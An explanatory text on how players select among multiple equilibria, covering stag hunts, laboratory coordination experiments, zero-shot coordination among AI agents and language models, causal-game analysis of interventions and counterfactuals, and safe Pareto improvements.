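Ann may do better to ask "what should we do?" than to ask what she should do given what Ben will do. According to the theories of team reasoning that Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed, people sometimes ask the first question. They look for the combination of actions that is best for the group, and then each does their part. In the stag hunt, that combination is for everyone to hunt stag. In the number game, team reasoners look for a rule that would produce a match if everybody followed it.

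This selects an equilibrium only if the players see themselves as a team and expect each other to do so. Suppose each hunter reasons as a team member with probability $\omega$ and otherwise hunts hare. If team reasoners hunt stag, each hunter's expected payoff is

$$4\omega^2 + 3(1-\omega)$$

which exceeds the 3 from always hunting hare only if $\omega$ is above 3/4. That is the same threshold as before. Team reasoning gives a good explanation of why someone might hunt stag without first predicting what the other will do, but a team member who has doubts about the other still needs a probability.

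A rival to team reasoning as an explanation of focal points is that people guess what others would choose without thinking and then match it, as in level-k reasoning. Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues compared the two explanations in experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham, published in 2010. About 50 people in each city answered 14 multiple-choice questions under one of three instructions: pick an answer, guess what another person would pick, or coordinate with another person. If coordinating only required guessing what others pick, the last two instructions should produce similar answers. One experiment supported team reasoning and the other supported the rival account, and the researchers concluded that people reason differently in different contexts.

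### Talking beforehand

If the hunters can talk, they might agree to hunt stag. Russell Cooper and colleagues tested this in 1992 with a stag hunt that paid each player 1,000 points if both took the risky action and 800 for the safe action, so the risk was worth taking only if a player was more than 80% sure the other would take it too. *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006) reports that coordination failure was widespread when the players couldn't communicate, remained significant when only one could send a message, and disappeared when both could.

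In theory, talk that costs nothing and binds nobody doesn't eliminate any equilibrium. If Ann ignores whatever Ben says, he may as well say anything, and then she is right to ignore him. The extra assumption is that people believe what they hear. Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that they may have no reason to. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* includes a stag hunt in which someone who hunts hare gets 3 if the other hunts stag and only 2 if the other hunts hare. In this version, Ben wants Ann to hunt stag whatever he is going to do himself, so he has a reason to announce "stag" in any case, and his announcement tells her nothing. (In the stag hunt where hare is always worth 3, a hare hunter gains nothing by lying.)

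Gary Charness tested Aumann's objection with one-way written messages. When players sent the message before choosing their action, they usually coordinated on the better equilibrium. Without messages, they generally played the risk-dominant one. In a prisoner's dilemma, players usually announced that they would cooperate but rarely did. People seem to trust messages more than Aumann's argument justifies, but not when the sender would gain by breaking the promise.

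### Effort in large and small groups

The best-known laboratory evidence against payoff dominance comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Groups of 14 to 16 students each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to each other. After every round they learned the lowest effort in the group, and each student earned, in dollars,

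$$0.60 + 0.20 \times \text{lowest effort} - 0.10 \times \text{own effort}$$

Any outcome in which everyone chooses the same effort is a strict equilibrium. If all choose 7, each earns \$1.30, and if all choose 1, each earns \$0.70. A student who chooses 7 while someone else chooses 1 earns \$0.10.

The students' efforts varied widely at first but quickly fell towards the worst equilibrium. According to Crawford, 72% had reached an effort of 1 within ten rounds. The experimenters then made effort free for five rounds. In the first of these, 84% of students chose 7, and 96% did by the fifth, so they evidently understood the game. When effort cost money again, 84% fell back to 1 within five rounds.

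When students played the same game in pairs, 90% of those with a fixed partner reached an effort of 7 within seven rounds. Efforts showed no clear trend when students got a new partner every round.

The larger the group, the more confident a student must be in each of the others before choosing 7. Suppose a student thinks that each of the others will independently choose 7 with probability $q$ and 1 otherwise. Choosing 7 is better than choosing 1 only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above 1/2. This requires $q$ to exceed 0.5 with one partner and 0.955 with fifteen others. Payoff dominance selects 7 regardless of group size. Risk dominance does better for pairs, because the losses from deviating are equal at 1 and 7, so it selects neither, and students who kept changing partners showed no clear preference.

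Past play can also determine which equilibrium is selected. In a second series of experiments, van Huyck and colleagues paid players in groups of nine according to the group's median effort and penalised them for being far from it. With three minor exceptions, every group converged on its first-round median, which varied considerably between groups. Nobody could have predicted a particular group's equilibrium from the payoffs alone.

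Devetag and Ortmann report that several teams replicated both results, including the collapse to low effort in groups as small as six. But later experiments also found many ways to avoid the collapse, such as raising the payoff of the best equilibrium, lowering the cost of effort, adding rounds or letting players change their effort in smaller steps. Roberto Weber got large groups to coordinate well by starting with small ones and adding members gradually. Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. That seems too strong a claim about life outside the laboratory, since experimenters chose these conditions and no one knows how common they are elsewhere. The experiments show that no single selection rule fits people's behaviour across group sizes, costs and histories.

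### AI agents that have never met

Programmers met the same problem when they trained AI agents to play cooperative games. The usual method, self-play, trains an agent with copies of itself. The copies often settle on an arbitrary convention that agents from another training run don't share. Zero-shot coordination is the task of cooperating with an independently developed partner at the first meeting. The developers may agree beforehand on a general training method, but not on how to play a particular game.

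Hengyuan Hu, Adam Lerer, Alex Peysakhovich and Jakob Foerster proposed a method in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020). They illustrated it with ten levers. Two players who pull the same lever each get 1 for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play leads a pair to agree on one of the nine, but independently trained agents who each favour one of these at random match only one time in nine. Other-play trains an agent to maximise

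$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\bigl[\,EU(\sigma_1, \phi(\sigma_2))\,\bigr]$$

where $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the nine equal levers. A convention that depends on labels does badly under this test. The agent therefore learns to pull the tenth lever, and so does every other agent trained in this way.

Other-play is close to the opposite of a focal point, because it is designed to ignore labels. It assumes that all developers use the method and recognise the same symmetries. Even then, several incompatible strategies can be optimal under other-play, as Johannes Treutlein and colleagues showed in 2021, so the developers need a further rule to break the tie.

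### Language models

Large language models, AI systems that work with text, can read the labels. They might therefore use focal points as people do. Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models the questions from Amsterdam and Nottingham, 90 times each with the answers in varying order. They measured success by the chance that two randomly chosen participants give the same answer,

$$\sum_j \frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

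where $m_j$ of the $n$ participants choose answer $j$. If seven people out of ten choose one answer and the other three all choose different ones, this is 42/90, or about 0.47.

When told simply to pick an answer, the seven open-weight models in the main comparison agreed with each other more than people did. When told to coordinate, they remained competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where they chose centrally positioned options too often. Asking them to choose the answer most culturally relevant to humans raised their performance to the human level or above. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote elaborate justifications and then chose the first option on the list, although the order was random.

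Aharon and colleagues also tested models in a game with some conflict of interest. Two players each propose an owner for every disc on a board. If they agree on a disc, its owner gets the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. With $k$ discs, each of the $2^k$ ways of agreeing is an equilibrium. Without special instructions, GPT-oss-120B earned 28.5 on average against the recorded choices of human players, who earned 32.0. The smaller GPT-oss-20B earned about the same, but the people paired with it earned only 18.8.

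The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that models cooperate surprisingly often in the prisoner's dilemma but do worse at coordinating in the battle of the sexes. Elif Akata and colleagues improved the models' coordination by asking them to predict the other player's move before choosing their own.

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, used nine small games to find out why models from different companies fail to coordinate. In one, Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal without penalty by switching a light on or leaving it off, or give up 5 points to remove the wall. She can also end the game, which earns the pair 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess, which earns them 0.5.

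"Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" are equally good conventions, each worth 10 if both players use it. But two strangers have an even chance of choosing different ones, so signalling and then guessing is worth 0 on average, while removing the wall guarantees 5. Pairs of different models averaged well below 5. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either convention, then used the light to mean "cat". GPT-5.2 interpreted it as "dog" and called this the natural convention.

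When Hayler and colleagues repeated the prompt 100 times, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of cases. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed it over 95% of the time when they saw a dog. The researchers then told each model that its partner was an identical copy, which should have helped any model with a settled idea of the natural convention. But GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5% of the time. Otherwise it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the light gave its partner no information. The two smaller models removed the wall about 50% of the time when they saw a dog.

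Newer models don't consistently do better. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast had high failure rates in seven of the nine games.

Labels helped in some games and hurt in others. When Hayler and colleagues asked models to write programs for both players, the programs coordinated almost perfectly in one card game because they all matched cards to actions in alphabetical order. This convention may fail if the agents read the rules in different languages, since "cat" comes before "dog" but the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). In another game, the programs could choose a lever worth slightly more than the others or one marked with a big red arrow. Either rule would have worked if both players had followed it, but Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs,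 while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff.

Communication also helps language models coordinate, but the benefit is fragile. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) studied a stag hunt that succeeds only if every agent hunts stag. Messages supported cooperation under normal conditions. When one agent promised to hunt stag and then didn't, the others noticed within a round, yet about half of them kept cooperating. Limiting who could talk to whom destroyed cooperation only if the agents knew about the limits. The agents' uncertainty about each other caused the breakdown, as in the human experiments with large groups.

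Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short text to include in every agent's instructions. Their version tells agents to avoid any signal or division of roles that they could swap for an equivalent one. With this text, the agents in the cat-and-dog game consistently removed the wall. Failure rates fell in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. The text acts as a selection rule in plain English and, like other-play, works only if both sides adopt it. It can also make agents too cautious. In a ten-round version of the game, they could have used the early rounds to establish a convention and then earned 10 in each later round, but they kept removing the wall for a certain 5.

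## Answering questions when several equilibria remain

Every selection rule needs an assumption that isn't part of the game, such as a shared culture or a particular kind of noise. An analyst who has no evidence for any such assumption can keep all the equilibria and work out what would be true in each. Each equilibrium gives the decision nodes different probability tables, which produces a different Bayesian network. A question about the game then has a set of answers, one for each equilibrium.

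### Rationality relations

Hammond and colleagues build this idea into the diagram. They give every node an extra parent that holds the node's table. The game fixes the table for a chance or utility node. For a decision node, the table is the decision rule, and arrows run to it from the other tables the agent considers when choosing a rule. In the job market game, the worker's rule depends on the firm's rule and on the worker's own payoffs. It doesn't depend directly on the firm's payoffs, which make no difference to a worker who already knows how the firm hires. The firm's rule also depends on the worker's, so the arrows between the two rules form a circle.

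A rationality relation specifies which decision rules are acceptable at a node, given all the other tables. It returns a set because an agent may have several equally good rules. For an agent $i$ who plays best responses, the relation at decision $D$ is

$$r_D(\sigma_{-D}) = \arg\max_{\tau_D}\, EU_i(\tau_D, \sigma_{-D})$$

where $\sigma_{-D}$ stands for the rules at all other decisions. If nobody goes to university, for example, the firm's relation returns every rule that hires all applicants without a degree, whatever the rule does with graduates.

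A strategy profile is a rational outcome if each of its rules belongs to the set that the relation at that node returns. With best responses and one decision per agent, the rational outcomes are the Nash equilibria. Other relations produce subgame perfect or trembling-hand perfect equilibria, or describe agents who settle for anything within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $R$ is the set of rational outcomes, the answer to "how probable is $x$, given that we have observed $z$?" is

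$$\{\,P^{\sigma}(x \mid z) \;:\; \sigma \in R,\; P^{\sigma}(z) > 0\,\}$$

The second condition discards equilibria in which the observation could not have happened. The set may be empty, because agents who forget may have no equilibrium in behavioural strategies.

### Seeing a graduate

Before we observe anything, the worker's expected utility in the job market game is 5 if nobody goes to university, 4 if half of the hard-working people go, and 7/2 if everyone goes. Seeing that the worker went rules out the equilibria in which nobody goes. In those where half of the hard-working people go, no lazy people go and the firm hires every graduate, so the worker gets 4. In those where everyone goes, a graduate is as likely to be lazy as hard-working and expects 7/2. The answer is therefore {7/2, 4}.

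Other observations also narrow the set. If we learn that the worker's rule is to go regardless of temperament, only 7/2 remains. If we see the firm reject an applicant without a degree, only the second equilibrium fits, because in the first family the firm hires all such applicants and in the third there are no such applicants. We could then conclude that a third of applicants without degrees are hard-working.

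Some answers are the same in every equilibrium. For example, if we already know that an applicant has a degree, we learn nothing more about their temperament from the fact that the firm hired them, because the firm saw only the degree. This follows from the arrows in the graph alone, so it holds for every strategy profile, including those in which the agents are not rational.

### Sets, bounds, quantifiers and averages

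Hammond and colleagues allow several ways of reporting an answer. For the worker's expected utility before any observation, they look like this:

| Form of answer | Worker's expected utility | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Set | 7/2, 4 or 5 | The analyst must find every equilibrium |
| Bounds | Between 7/2 and 5 | The gaps disappear, and so do the links between answers |
| Quantified statement | At least 7/2 in every equilibrium, above 4 in some | Each question gets only a yes or a no |
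| Average under a prior | 25/6, if the three families are equally likely | The analyst needs probabilities for the equilibria |

A set loses no information, but it can be enormous and very slow to compute, since even looking for a second equilibrium is NP-hard. Bounds are easier to read, but finding them can be NP-hard too. Bounds on separate quantities can also mislead when we combine them. For example, the share of people who go to university lies between 0 and 1, and the worker's expected utility lies between 7/2 and 5, but no equilibrium has both a share of 1 and an expected utility of 5.

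The safest conclusions are those that hold in every equilibrium. The firm's expected utility is 1/2 in all of them, so its owner doesn't need to know which one the agents will play. But a single unreasonable equilibrium can make such a conclusion false, which is one practical reason to apply refinements first. A conclusion that holds in at least one equilibrium is easier to establish but much weaker.

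An average gives a single number, and the analyst can update it. Suppose each family has prior probability 1/3. The worker goes to university with probability 0 in the first, 1/4 in the second and 1 in the third. After we see a graduate, the second therefore has probability 1/5 and the third 4/5, and the worker's expected utility is

$$\tfrac15 \times 4 + \tfrac45 \times \tfrac72 = 3.6$$

The prior is hard to justify. Treating the families as equally likely is no more natural than treating the individual equilibria as equally likely. The latter would give the second family's single equilibrium almost no weight, because the first and third families each contain infinitely many.

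All these answers assume that the agents play some equilibrium. Hammond and colleagues point out that the analyst may replace the set of equilibria with any other set of strategy profiles. If we assume only that both agents use rationalizable strategies, the worker's expected utility can be as low as −3/2, when everyone goes to university and the firm hires only people without degrees. It can still be as high as 5.

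### Secret and public interventions

A worker's decision to go to university may be evidence of their temperament, but not if they were ordered to go. To represent an order, we set the worker's decision to "go" and delete the arrows into it. This makes sense only if the arrows stand for causes and not just correlations. A MAID whose arrows stand for causes under every strategy profile is a causal game.

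Suppose first that the firm doesn't know about the order. It then keeps the rule it had in whichever equilibrium the agents were playing. If it hires graduates with probability $r_1$, the worker expects

$$\tfrac12(5r_1 - 1) + \tfrac12(5r_1 - 2) = 5r_1 - \tfrac32$$

In the second and third families $r_1$ is 1, which gives 7/2. In the first, no graduates apply, so $r_1$ can be anything from 0 to 1, and the answers fill the interval from −3/2 to 7/2. Hammond and colleagues give only the two endpoints, which are correct if the firm would either reject or hire every graduate.

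If the firm knows about the order when it chooses its rule, it faces a new game in which everyone goes. As in the third family, it then hires every graduate, and the worker gets exactly 7/2.

Hammond and colleagues also consider a lottery that sends each worker to university with probability 1/2. If the lottery is public, the firm knows that a degree is no evidence of temperament and hires everybody. The worker's expected utility is then 5 − ½ × 3/2 = 17/4, where 3/2 is the average utility lost by getting a degree. If the lottery is secret, the worker's expected utility is ½(5$r_1$ − 3/2) + ½ × 5$r_0$, where $r_0$ is the probability that the firm hires someone without a degree. Across the three families, this can be anything from 7/4 to 17/4.

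| Worker's expected utility | Firm doesn't know | Firm knows |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone must go** | −3/2 to 7/2 | 7/2 |
| **Lottery for places** | 7/4 to 17/4 | 17/4 |

Hammond and colleagues call the interventions in the left-hand column post-policy and those in the right-hand column pre-policy. They differ in what the agents know when they choose their rules, not in the order of events. In this game a public intervention gives a more precise answer, because it fixes the worker's rule and leaves the firm with a single-agent problem. We still can't tell whether the public lottery would help the worker, because it is better than an equilibrium worth 4 or 7/2 but worse than one worth 5.

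### An example from deterrence

Vonk and colleagues apply causal games to a deterrer who is strong or weak with equal probability and sends either an explicit threat or a vague one. An adversary sees both the threat and the deterrer's strength, then decides whether to attack. The deterrer gets 1 if there is no attack. After an attack, it gets 0 if strong and −1 if weak. The adversary gets −1000 from attacking a strong deterrer and 1 from attacking a weak one. We assume it gets 0 from holding back.

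Vonk and colleagues examine one equilibrium, in which strong deterrers send explicit threats, weak ones send vague threats, and the adversary attacks only the weak ones. If we observe an explicit threat, the deterrer must be strong and its expected utility is 1. If allies secretly force the deterrer to send an explicit threat whatever its strength, its expected utility is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0.

But the game has eight equilibria in pure strategies, and the first answer is not the same in all of them:

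| Deterrer's strategy | Number of equilibria | Utility if we observe an explicit threat | Utility if allies force one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit only if strong | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Always explicit | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Explicit only if weak | 2 | −1 | 0 or −1/2 |
| Never explicit | 2 | no such threat occurs | 0 or −1/2 |

The answer of −1/2 requires the adversary to attack a strong deterrer who unexpectedly sends an explicit threat, at a loss of 1000. Subgame perfection rules this out. Forcing the threat then gives the deterrer an expected utility of 0 in every equilibrium, the same as without any intervention, so it makes no difference. But observing a threat may be good or bad news for the deterrer even under subgame perfection, because the threat's meaning depends on a convention that the payoffs don't determine.

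### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual question combines an observation with an intervention. For instance, we observe that a worker didn't go to university, and ask how well off they would have been if they had gone and the firm had kept the same rule. For each equilibrium that fits the observation, we use the observation to update our beliefs about the worker, set the decision to "go", and then calculate the result.

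In the first family, nobody goes to university, so we can't infer anything about temperament from the observation, and the answer is again $5r_1 - 3/2$ for any $r_1$ from 0 to 1. In the second, someone without a degree is hard-working with probability 1/3. A degree would have reduced their payoff by 5/3 on average and guaranteed them a job, so their expected payoff would have been 5 − 5/3 = 10/3. The third family is inconsistent with the observation, so the answers again fill the interval from −3/2 to 7/2. Hammond and colleagues give only 7/2, which is correct only if the agents are playing a first-family equilibrium in which the firm would hire every graduate.

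When agents randomise, their decision rules alone can't settle some questions about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a firm hires half of the applicants with degrees and half of those without, and has just rejected someone without a degree. We want to know whether a degree would have helped. If the firm tosses a separate coin for each kind of applicant, the chance of a job would have been 1/2. If it uses one coin and hires on heads in either case, a degree would have made no difference. If heads means "hire only graduates" and tails means "hire only people without degrees", a degree would certainly have helped. The decision rule is the same in all three cases. Hammond and colleagues assume separate, independent draws, which suits behavioural strategies but is an extra assumption.

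When a counterfactual involves a public change, we must also ask which equilibrium the agents would have played. Take Ann and Ben's stag hunt with Cara, the trader, who earns 8 from stag equipment if both hunt stag and nothing from it otherwise. Suppose we know that the hunters are playing the equilibrium in which both hunt hare. What would Cara have earned if a law had required her to bring stag equipment?

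We can apply what Hammond and colleagues call the simplicity principle, which means solving the changed game from scratch and ignoring which equilibrium the agents actually played. Cara could then have earned 8, 4.5 or 0, depending on which of the three equilibria the hunters had chosen. This seems wrong, because the hunters don't care what Cara brings and had no reason to behave differently. Under the closest possible world principle, we keep as many of the actual decision rules as the change allows, so the hunters still hunt hare and Cara gets 0. Hammond and colleagues give an algorithm for the second principle but use the first in their examples, because it is simpler and closer to earlier work.

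It is harder to say what would have happened if the change had affected the hunters themselves. If they hunt stag when a hare is worth 3, they would probably also have hunted stag if a hare had been worth 2.9, since the change only makes stag more attractive. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) turns judgements like this into formal assumptions called outcome correspondences. An outcome correspondence lists, for each outcome of one game, the outcomes that could occur in another game with the same players. Here "both hunt stag" corresponds only to "both hunt stag", while "both hunt hare" could correspond to anything, because the lower value of a hare might have changed the hunters' minds.

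### Safe Pareto improvements

With the right correspondences, we can sometimes tell that one game is better than another for all the players without knowing how they would play either. The idea comes from Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. In their main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each can demand the desert or refrain, and can do so with or without raising an army:

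| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Raising an army strictly dominates not raising one, so only the top left quarter of the table matters. That quarter has two pure equilibria, and in each, one country gets the desert. If both countries demand it, there is a war.

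Each parliament leaves the decision to a representative whose judgement it trusts, and neither parliament has probabilities for what the representatives will do. The parliaments could agree to settle for 1 each, but a parliament that expects the other side to back down would refuse, because it expects to get 2.

Oesterheld and Conitzer propose a different agreement. Both parliaments instruct their representatives not to raise an army, and to treat a clash of demands as if it were worth −3 to each of them, for example by paying them accordingly. The representatives then face this game:

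| | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand, no army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, no army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

This game differs from the one the representatives would have played with armies only in the names of the actions, so they should make the same choices. But if both demand the desert, there is no war, and the countries really get 1 each instead of −3. Every other outcome is worth the same as before. Both countries therefore do at least as well as they would have done, whatever their representatives choose.

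The artificial −3 is essential because if the representatives cared about the true payoffs, demanding would strictly dominate refraining, and both would always demand. A country that would have got 2 because the other backed down would then get only 1. Each country's instructions must also be conditional on the other's, since a country that kept its army while the other gave its army up would get 5.

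Formally, let $\Pi(G)$ be the outcome if the representatives play game $G$. A game $G'$ is a safe Pareto improvement on $G$ if it is certain that

$$u_i(\Pi(G')) \ge u_i(\Pi(G)) \quad \text{for every player } i$$

The argument for the desert uses two assumptions about $\Pi$:

- Removing strictly dominated actions doesn't change how the representatives play.
- They play isomorphic games in the same way. Two games are isomorphic if we can turn one into the other by renaming actions, multiplying each player's utilities by a positive number and adding a constant.

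Some games are isomorphic in more than one way, as when two drivers can both keep left or both keep right. For such games, *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) assumes only that the outcomes match under one of the possible renamings.

The second assumption is the more doubtful one. People coordinate on London because of its name, so renaming actions can change what they do. The representatives might also become bolder once they know that no army is involved. If Bob would have backed down from a war but doesn't back down now, Aliceland gets 1 instead of 2. The guarantee depends on this assumption, which is still much more modest than a prediction of which equilibrium the representatives will play.

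### Later work on safe improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer later extended the idea to anyone choosing a game for others to play. They describe it as an application of dominance, where the unknown state of the world is how the players would resolve each game. In general, it is co-NP-complete to decide whether a list of outcome correspondences implies that one game is a safe improvement on another, so probably no efficient method works for every case. But for several natural kinds of correspondence, including the two assumptions above, one can find every such implication in polynomial time by simple steps such as chaining one correspondence to the next.

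In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) consider players who do have beliefs about how their delegates will act. The delegates are computer programs, and a pair of them can "renegotiate" by replacing an inefficient default outcome with one that is at least as good for both players.

The desert example works only because the original game has dominated actions that the players can put to use. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how payments can remove this limitation. Their players first play a "token game", for example by writing down actions on paper, and commit themselves in advance to what they will do and pay after each result. One version uses this game of chicken:

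| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Player 1 swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

The payoffs add up to −18 after a crash and to 6 otherwise. The players agree that if both write "dare", they will choose an outcome worth 6 in total instead of crashing, pay 24 to an outsider, and divide the loss so that each ends up with −9. The token game therefore has the same payoffs as the original, and the players have no reason to play it differently. But before they play, they can sell the right to receive the 24 and split the price.

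A buyer who expects the mixed equilibrium, in which each player dares with probability 1/6, should pay up to 24/36 = 2/3. If the players play that equilibrium, the sale raises their total expected payoff from 16/3 to 6, the highest total possible in the game. They gain at any positive price, whatever they believe about each other. The buyer needs probabilities, but has no stake in the game and no reason to misstate them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also require that the buyer can't influence the players and that the players don't learn the price until afterwards, since knowing it might change their beliefs about each other.

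Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested other kinds of token game on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Letting the players pay each other made safe improvements much more common and more valuable. Payments also tended to make agreement harder, because a game may have many safe improvements and payments let the players divide the gains in different ways. Each improvement is safe compared with the original game, but players who can't agree on one end up playing the original game.
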